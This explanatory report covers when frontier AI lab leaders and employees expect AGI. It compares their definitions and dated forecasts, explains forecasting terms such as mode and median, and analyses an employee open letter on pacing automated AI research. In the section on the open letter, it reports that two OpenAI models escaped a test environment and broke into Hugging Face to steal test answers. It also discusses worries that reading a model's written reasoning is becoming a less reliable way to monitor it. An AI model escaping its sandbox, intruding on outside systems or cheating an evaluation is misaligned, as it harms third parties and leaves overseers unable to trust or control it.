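# When frontier AI lab leaders and staff expect AGI, and how that expectation shapes their work and lives

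## What "AGI" and "timelines" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, not just at one task, such as playing Go. A "timeline" is an estimate of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive. Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems have short timelines, meaning they expect AGI, or AI that can carry out AI research by itself, within a few years. Some of them run companies, choose jobs and plan families accordingly.

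The companies in this report are called frontier labs, a term that *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses only for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. AGI was an eccentric goal when the first of these efforts, DeepMind, began in 2010. Demis Hassabis co-founded the company and still runs it. At that time even research on neural networks, the technique behind today's leading models, was career suicide in academia, according to 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him. When OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2018, The Next Web's reporter still had to explain the term to readers in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). In September 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AGI was close and opened an institute to study what comes next, as Constantin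 (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

### Three definitions and one machine

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" allows for a system that still fails at a good deal of that work. The definition doesn't specify whether to count by tasks, jobs or wages, or whether to include physical work. Whether physical work counts matters a lot, because a system without a body can't do jobs such as fixing a boiler. OpenAI has not always used this definition. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* referred to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and when chief executive Sam Altman restated the mission in *Our principles* (2026), he gave no definition.

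Anthropic mostly avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes it and instead writes of "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots remotely. The definition also requires millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

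In an interview with Big Technology, Hassabis defined AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", up to the level of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to come up with a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity, not just solve a hard problem in physics. In another interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a machine could arrive at relativity from the information Einstein had at the time, or invent Go rather than win at it. He also wanted robust performance across every cognitive task, with no surprising weak spots. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he now calls the physics part the "Einstein Test" and says his definition has never changed.

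Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Under the Charter's definition, those failures would not rule Astra out if it does better than people at more than half of paid work. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the Charter contains no method for answering it. Under Hassabis's definition, the same failures disqualify Astra regardless of whether it could come up with general relativity. Amodei's definition also seems to exclude it, since a system more skilled than the best humans at all remote work should not fail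 at tasks that ordinary experts can finish.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Hassabis still placed AGI in the future, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. These statements don't necessarily mean that the two men disagreed about what any machine could do.

### Why many forecasts are now about AI research

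The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites those figures in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group has mostly stopped using the term AGI, except as a loose label, and instead forecasts narrower milestones, most of them steps in the automation of AI research and development.

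One reason for that choice is that AI research may well be automated before most other work, according to Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and academics. Nearly all of the research is done on computers, and success is often easy to measure, so an AI system can try a change and check whether it helped. The first company to automate AI research would gain a large lead over its rivals, and the companies already have unmatched data on how their own researchers work.

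The milestone is also easier to check. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to turn Amodei's description into testable claims. It arrived at three: powerful AI could automate AI research, most remote scientific work, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It judged the first relatively easy to settle, at least for people who work at an AI company. Outsiders might have to wait, because a lab can keep its strongest systems in-house.

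Two other terms describe what might follow AGI. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) means that AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. It comes in degrees. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the loop had already started, because AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and that a generation of AI able to build the next one autonomously might be only a year or two away. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by RSI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Chan and colleagues describe it as years of progress compressed into months or less.

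AI can help build better AI without causing an intelligence explosion. Better AI acts as a larger and faster research workforce, which speeds up progress, but ideas also get harder to find, which slows it. Researchers express the balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the doubling before. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months. If *r* is 1.56, a value the AI Futures Project once used, the next takes a little over nine months and the one after that about seven. If *r* is 0.8, they take about fourteen and seventeen months, and the acceleration fades.

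Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Those conditions may well not hold, because experiments need computing power, some research tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can last three months or more. The AI Futures Project's newer model is also less dramatic, since in its median case better research judgement alone does not make successive doublings any faster.

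*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of the group's two intermediate milestones, the *Automated Coder* (AC), as an AI good enough that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The lab wouldn't necessarily lay anyone off, since engineers and AI together might still do better than either alone. The formal definition compares two imaginary projects, one with human coders and no AI, and the other with AI coders and no humans. The milestone is reached when the AI-only project moves as fast as the human-only one while using no more than 5% of its computing power on the coding systems.

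Besides writing code, researchers have to choose a direction, decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power and interpret the results. People in the field call this skill research taste. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) can code and also has research taste. A lab with a SAR would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Formally, a SAR must qualify as an Automated Coder and, using 1% of the lab's computing power, match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the lab's best.

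### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Nobody who forecasts AI carefully thinks they know the year. A considered timeline spreads probability over many years, with some left over for "much later" and "never". Here is an invented forecaster's timeline for AGI, as she might draw it up at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
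|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 15% | 51% |
| 2030 | 11% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

Her single most likely year for AGI, the *mode*, is 2027. Her *median*, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is the very end of 2029. The median is later because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before tomorrow but could take decades, and the probability on those distant dates makes the median later without changing the mode.

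A newspaper might run the headline "Expert predicts AGI in 2027" about an expert who thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. If another newspaper reports her median some months later under the headline "Expert pushes back AGI to 2029", readers will think she has moved her forecast back two years, even though her probabilities haven't changed.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying, as a co-author admitted in *Introducing AI 2027* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. When the group released a new model at the end of the year, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's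 median. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later, so the newspapers were right that his forecast had shifted, but they had also counted the difference between a mode and a median as part of the shift.

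Forecasters can also cause confusion by leaving out the probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research pointed out that "expect" sounds like better than even odds, while other Anthropic statements use words like "could", which suggest lower odds. Redwood's working guess was about 50%. The probability matters when judging the forecast later, because about half of a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions will fail, so one miss is weak evidence against the forecaster.

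Forecasters also sometimes leave out the conditions behind their dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The dates now assume no such slowdown and development as fast as is technically feasible, so they are early for anyone who expects serious regulation.

### Forecasts, targets and slogans

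A forecast is a claim about how likely something is by a given date, while a target is a date by which an organisation intends to have done something. An organisation can sensibly set a target it has only a 30% chance of meeting, if the attempt concentrates effort. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target, so it would be a mistake to read it as the company's median forecast.

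In its Charter, OpenAI based a rule on a forecast. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means a median forecast of less than two years.

"AGI" is sometimes used as a slogan, with no probability or plan attached. At the press briefing before Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become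 a marketing term, a use Hassabis has objected to. By the end of launch day, some coverage had dropped Brockman's hedges. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presented his remark about what one might reasonably feel as a statement of fact.

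## When lab leaders expect AGI

Most frontier lab leaders who have put a year on AGI now put it before 2030. They mean different things by it, and some of their most striking statements of 2026 had no year in them at all. Here is the latest statement from each of ten current or former leaders that comes with a date, or comes closest to having one:

| Leader | Date of statement | Prediction | Expected date | Confidence |
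|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |
| Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI) | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target, no probability |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Early 2026 | Human-level cognition | Within ten years, perhaps one or two | 90% for ten years, a "hunch" for one or two |
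| Jared Kaplan (Anthropic) | December 2025 | AI able to do most white-collar work | Late 2027 to late 2028 | None given |
| Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Early 2026 | Agents that do work and oversee one another | 2026–2027 | None given |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | 2028 or 2029 | "It's soon" |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | Same view since 2009 | AGI, at least in a minimal form | By 2028 | 50% |
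| Elon Musk (xAI) | Late 2025 | AGI, then AI smarter than all people combined | 2026, then 2030 | "I think", then "confident" |
| Ilya Sutskever (SSI, formerly OpenAI) | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | A range, no probability |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight" | None given |

Only Amodei and Legg gave a number for their confidence, so the other forecasts will be hard to score. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave neither a number nor a year. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes his claim that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people on all fronts, is "in sight", and notes that Meta has a division and a multibillion-dollar budget for building it. The spending suggests that he takes the goal seriously.

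Kaplan and Clark, both co-founders of Anthropic, predicted what AI will do at work. Kaplan told the Guardian in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years. He also thought that people would have to decide sometime between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Clark described a shift from "talkers" in 2023 and 2024 to "doers" in 2026 and 2027, with swarms of agents overseeing each other, according to Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, an undated digest of lab leaders' statements. A company could have such swarms well before it had anything Hassabis would call AGI.

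Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is listed with a company target because he writes more about conditions than dates. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research "is not 'getting there'" but keeping people involved in the process, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He seems to more or less assume that labs will get there, but he expects progress to depend increasingly on whether they can monitor their models. One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Pachocki thinks this is becoming less reliable. If he is right, a lab that knows how to build its next system might still have to wait until it can monitor that system well enough.

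### Did the date move, or the definition?

Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did in 2025, though he hasn't changed his definition of it. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that in June 2025 he was talking about colonising the galaxy with AGI's help "beginning in 2030". In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he predicted 2030, "plus or minus a year". By October he was telling The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

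Part of that change is only the passage of time. Someone who expected AGI in the middle of 2030 would have said "four years" in June and "less than four" in October without changing their mind. But the middle of Hassabis's October window is around spring 2029, so he also brought his date forward by a year or a little more. How his estimate changed before that is less certain, because Kanchwala notes that other outlets quote him giving longer windows at Davos and at a summit in India early in the year.

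He gave some reasons at Stanford: AI agents had become useful in people's work that year, and several technologies he had thought were further off were arriving together. 澎湃新闻 also links the October forecast to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs. The company's system is reportedly more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases. This progress is weak evidence about AGI because the system is specialised.

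Altman's definition of AGI has shifted more than his predicted date. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think and it will matter much less", as Heath reported from the New York Times DealBook Summit. He said that the world would carry on mostly as before, that a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence would follow, and that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised about AGI belonged to that later period. Predicting a less consequential event made an early date easier to defend.

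A month later Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, according to Futurism. That month he also said that OpenAI had five levels for measuring progress and that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred to ask which level a system had reached. He also cited ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose creators counted 85% as a pass and on which OpenAI's next model had scored 87.5%. That score didn't settle whether the model was AGI, and he continued to predict that AGI was still to come.

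Altman's dates stayed roughly the same. Early in 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. That September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot, according to Fortune (2025). The second date is about a year later, but it is for more capable systems, so it doesn't show that he pushed AGI back.

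Amodei's definition has been fairly steady, but his dates have moved slightly later. At Davos in January 2025 he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". In early 2026 his hunch was one to two years, which means 2027 or 2028. The two ranges overlap in 2027, so this is a smaller change than the one Hassabis made in the opposite direction.

The 90% chance that Amodei gives for AGI within ten years doesn't by itself imply a date as early as his hunch. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hadn't arrived already, 90% over ten years would mean about 21% each year and a median of three years. To get a median of one to two years, he would have to think AGI much more likely to arrive in the next couple of years than in the years after them. Or his hunch may be the mode, the single most likely date, rather than the median.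 The remarks that Frontier Voices summarises don't make this clear.

Musk has moved his nearest date back a year at a time. Late in 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. A year later he told the podcast Moonshots, "I think we'll hit [AGI] next year in '26", according to Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement*. He has not changed the date of his longer forecast, that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, but he went from "100%" to "confident" about it.

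For seventeen years, Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He now divides the path into stages. Minimal AGI can reliably do the thinking that ordinary people do every day, full AGI reaches genius level across domains, and superintelligence comes after that. Judging by their statements, Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two, despite his reputation as the cautious one. He now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and defines it much as Legg defines full AGI, while Legg's forecast requires only minimal AGI.

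### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In July 2026 Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk had been arguing the same since January and repeated it that summer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* cited both remarks along with Hassabis's line that "we're standing in the foothills of the singularity", and concluded that the people building frontier AI increasingly think they have already crossed the threshold.

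Hassabis's full sentence, which he explained at Stanford, made the weaker claim that, looking back in ten years' time, we would realise that these had been the foothills of the singularity. By "singularity" he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, and he chose the word partly because he thought society needed to hear that it didn't have long to prepare. He expected AGI in about 2030 and said there was "a lot more work" to do.

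Musk uses "singularity" differently, for something that can begin before AGI arrives. In the Moonshots interview, he said that we were in the singularity and, moments later, that AGI would come the following year.

Altman has since softened his wording. On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Models had become more capable in the five months since July, so the change doesn't suggest that his forecast had slipped. He was probably never using "singularity" to mean a particular point in time.

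Whether the singularity has started depends on how it is defined. Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition it has probably begun, because AI systems already do part of the research behind their successors. Sanders defines it as the point where AI advances so rapidly that it transcends human control and comprehension. That hasn't happened. People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, and the labs have not reached full recursive self-improvement.

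### The talk of AGI around Astra

Talk of AGI resumed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Just before the launch, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, talked openly about AGI having arrived.

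Brockman was more specific in an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, published the day after the release (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to a Chinese summary by 卜 (*OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*). This forecast can be tested, because it would be wrong if the model after Astra came out and most people still didn't think it was AGI. It is also a forecast about how people will use the word, and OpenAI has a good deal of influence over that.

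In early December, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He gave no date for AGI in that remark. OpenAI's leaders now talk mostly about automated research and superintelligence, perhaps because they think AGI has more or less arrived and see little reason to forecast it.

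### The case for later dates

Hassabis has named three abilities that he thinks current systems lack. The first is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a model's underlying network normally stays as it was when training ended, so the model has to rely on notes or whatever fits into its working memory. The second is coherent planning over years, rather than the minutes today's systems manage. The third is consistent performance within a single subject. He calls current models "jagged intelligences" because they can win gold at a mathematics olympiad and then fail at elementary arithmetic when someone rewords the question. General models also play chess worse than a weak amateur, which he considers disqualifying.

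In January 2026 Hassabis thought closing these gaps would take one or two more breakthroughs, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He shortened his timeline in October although Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes, so he must expect the breakthroughs soon. He said at Stanford that the leading labs could see what was missing and were all working on it.

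The gaps also matter less for automating AI research than for AGI in Hassabis's sense. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to be good at chess. It might get by without continual learning if it kept good records and most research could be split into tasks of a few days. Automated researchers could then help find the missing breakthroughs. Choosing what a lab should work on for the next two years is harder to split up, so Hassabis's point about planning is a serious objection there.

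Sutskever now thinks that the age of pure scaling, or improving models just by training them with more data and computing power, is over. His view matters because few people did more to show that scaling works. He co-founded OpenAI and oversaw its GPT models before leaving to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He compares current models to a student who has memorised 10,000 competitive programming problems but can't design real software. He suspects that researchers unintentionally shape training around the tests used to judge their models, so scores rise faster than general ability.

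Sutskever thinks AI is missing something like emotion. In much of today's training, a model gets feedback only at the end of a long task, while people have a rough sense much earlier of whether they're making progress. He cites a stroke patient who lost the capacity for emotion and, despite a normal IQ, could no longer make even trivial decisions. He wants AI to learn a "value function", a quick estimate of how promising a course of action is. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

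Altman and Brockman are betting against Sutskever with hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres and chips. Amodei still compares intelligence to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are known. Hassabis shares some of Sutskever's doubts about pure scaling, but he too is building data centres that draw gigawatts of power. These investments could be worthwhile even if Sutskever is partly right, because large amounts of computing power would also help a lab test new ideas quickly.

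Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years before leaving to start a company, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. They write one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each choice depends on the text before it, so LeCun argues that mistakes compound. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, a 500-token answer has a 61% chance of staying on course, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

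LeCun also thinks that text contains too little about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. The largest language models get about as much data from nearly all public text, but the child understands far more about how objects behave. LeCun would rather train systems on video and other sensory data, so that they learn to predict what will happen in the world and can use those predictions to plan.

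The argument about compounding mistakes is much weaker now, because it assumes that models don't correct their mistakes. Current models check their steps, run tests and start again. A long mathematical proof should be close to the worst case for them, since one wrong step ruins it, but in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

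Hassabis has a partial answer to the argument about the physical world. He told his Stanford audience that probably the only scientific surprise he'd had in fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, worked on language. His theory is that language contains more about the world than linguists thought. The people who rate a model's answers during training also pass on some of their experience of the physical world through their ratings, though only in a "very low bandwidth way". This might explain how a model can predict that a dropped glass will break, but not how it would learn to catch one. LeCun's argument is therefore still a good reason to expect later dates for AI that can do physical work, but a much weaker one for AI that can do AI research, which people do on computers.

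AGI could also arrive later than expected if labs slow down on purpose. Altman said in December that his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He said its extent and speed would have to be limited. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until labs share safety standards. Hassabis would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer.

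Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposal is a clue to his timeline, because waits that short are worth proposing only if models already speed up the work on their successors and new generations come quickly. If AGI were four generations away, the waits would delay it by only eight to twelve months.

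### Where the leaders agree and where they part

Even the sceptics expect AGI soon by most people's standards. Sutskever's range begins in 2030, and in October 2024 LeCun thought that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. Both think machines could achieve it in principle. Sutskever argues that this must be so because the brain is a biological computer, and a digital computer can do everything the brain does. Nearly all the leaders in Frontier Voices also worry that institutions used to changes that take decades will have only a few years to adapt.

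Lab leaders disagree about whether known methods are enough to reach AGI. If they are, as Amodei believes, the date depends mostly on computing power and engineering, which a company can plan for. If new ideas are needed, as Sutskever and LeCun believe, the date depends on when someone has them, which is much harder to predict.

Lab leaders also disagree about how sure anyone should be. Hassabis said at Stanford that the future was hugely uncertain and that some of his peers were "way too certain." But his own forecast in that conversation had a margin of only a year on either side. By October he had moved to 2028 or 2029, and one of those years was outside his earlier range.

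Lab leaders may disagree most about what AGI will do when it arrives. Hassabis expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and said in a recorded World Economic Forum session at Davos that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". In 2024, Altman expected the world to go on in mostly the same way after AGI until superintelligence arrived. Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 could therefore disagree by many years about when ordinary life will change.

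## When other lab employees expect AGI

No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of when its staff expect AGI. Journalists ask lab leaders for a date in almost every interview, but hardly anyone asks the thousands of people who work for them. The evidence comes from interviews with a handful of researchers, the comments on an open letter, and polls that Anthropic ran for other purposes. Most of it is about how seriously employees take the automation of AI research, with very little about when they expect AGI.

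### Interviews with lab researchers

Field and colleagues have probably done the most careful study. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 AI researchers about the automation of AI research, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven declined or didn't reply. They found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants or contacts at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues tried to include sceptics, and asked participants to suggest people who might disagree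 with them. Even so, a lab employee who never thinks about self-improving AI was unlikely to be in the sample.

The interviewers asked how participants expected AI to speed up AI research, which milestones they would watch for, whether they expected an intelligence explosion and how often their colleagues talked about it. They never asked when AGI would arrive, so nobody can calculate a median date from their results. One lab researcher volunteered something close to a date. This person planned on the assumption that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months, a trend in data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Perhaps five more doublings, which would take twenty months, would bring that length to 40 hours, about a working week, in spring 2027, though that is well short of AGI by most definitions.

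The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and the former lab researchers disagreed among themselves. All the lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. A PhD student told the interviewers that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

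Agreement among seven people is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only 65% of lab researchers had such discussions, seven picked at random would still all report them about 5% of the time, and Field and colleagues didn't pick at random. Also, not everyone who discusses the subject expects it to happen soon. One of the seven mentioned lab colleagues who are "not believers in AGI or something" but join the conversations anyway, and another expected gradual change rather than a sudden explosion. The counts are also slightly uncertain because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the transcripts into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles".

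The study is therefore good evidence of how lab researchers reason, but not of how many hold each view. It is also more than a year old, and in July 2026 Max Kaufmann, an Anthropic employee, wrote that things were going "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago".

### What 1,134 signatures reveal

Kaufmann was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there was "a real risk" of AI developing faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did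 not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from the first day, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison. xAI was conspicuously absent, as thezvi noted.

thezvi also quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The low percentages don't mean that most employees disagreed. Many may not have heard about the statement in time, and others may agree but dislike signing things.

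The signatures are decent evidence against very long timelines among those who signed, since few people would bother to sign if they thought automated AI research was thirty years away. But they are hardly any evidence for choosing between 2028 and 2035. The sentence about automating AI research describes what companies believe, and it contains the word "could". A researcher who gave automated AI research only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 could sign in good faith, because a 10% chance of losing control of AI is worth preparing for. A colleague who put the chance at 90% might refuse out of distrust of the government or fear of helping China.

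The signatories' comments support this. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think progress was dangerously fast yet, but thought it could become so over the next couple of years. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also concluded from several of the comments that people signed without agreeing with each other.

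Recent events also played a part. Shortly before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, asked David Krueger, one of the three researchers behind the interview study, why people had signed. He guessed that for many it was "a general sense of uneasiness". Someone who signed because of the July break-in may have no particular view about what models will do in 2029.

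### "Two years or four"

Seventy of the signatories left comments, and about half a dozen of the comments mention a number of years. Only Michael Tontchev, who leads a team at Meta that builds safety tests, gave his own range for something like AGI. He expected superhuman AI "very soon (within 3-10 years)", or between 2029 and 2036. That is later than most lab leaders' dates for AGI, although superhuman AI is a higher bar. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and Dawn Song of Meta wrote something similar about recursive self-improvement and "the next few years". Both were describing what other people think, and people can call an event plausible even if they give it only a one in ten chance.

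An anonymous Anthropic employee came closest to describing opinion inside a lab. The employee wrote that politicians and other outsiders have no idea that people at the labs are arguing over whether AI will be improving itself beyond human control "in two years or four". That would mean mid-2028 or mid-2030. Kaplan and Amodei have given similar dates, so this is a believable description of what people at Anthropic discuss.

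It is much weaker as a description of what employees believe on average. One unnamed person wrote it to alarm readers who thought AI's capabilities might be marketing. Outsiders can't tell whether the writer is a researcher or works in sales, or which colleagues took part in the debate. Employees who expect the event in fifteen years, or never, may stay out of such conversations. The event is also more extreme than AGI. If AI escapes human control in 2028 by improving itself, it will presumably have matched human researchers some time before.

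Two Anthropic employees have described how AI is changing their work without predicting when AGI will arrive, so their comments are mainly evidence about the present. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training, wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He didn't know where this would stop. Alex Cloud no longer writes code, though a year earlier he wrote all his own and asked Claude for suggestions. People whose jobs have changed this much in a year have some reason to expect AGI soon.

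### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has asked its staff a question much closer to a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company used automated tests to check whether a model had reached it, but its models now pass nearly all of those tests, so it polled employees. It published the results in system cards, the documents labs release with their models to describe how they tested them.

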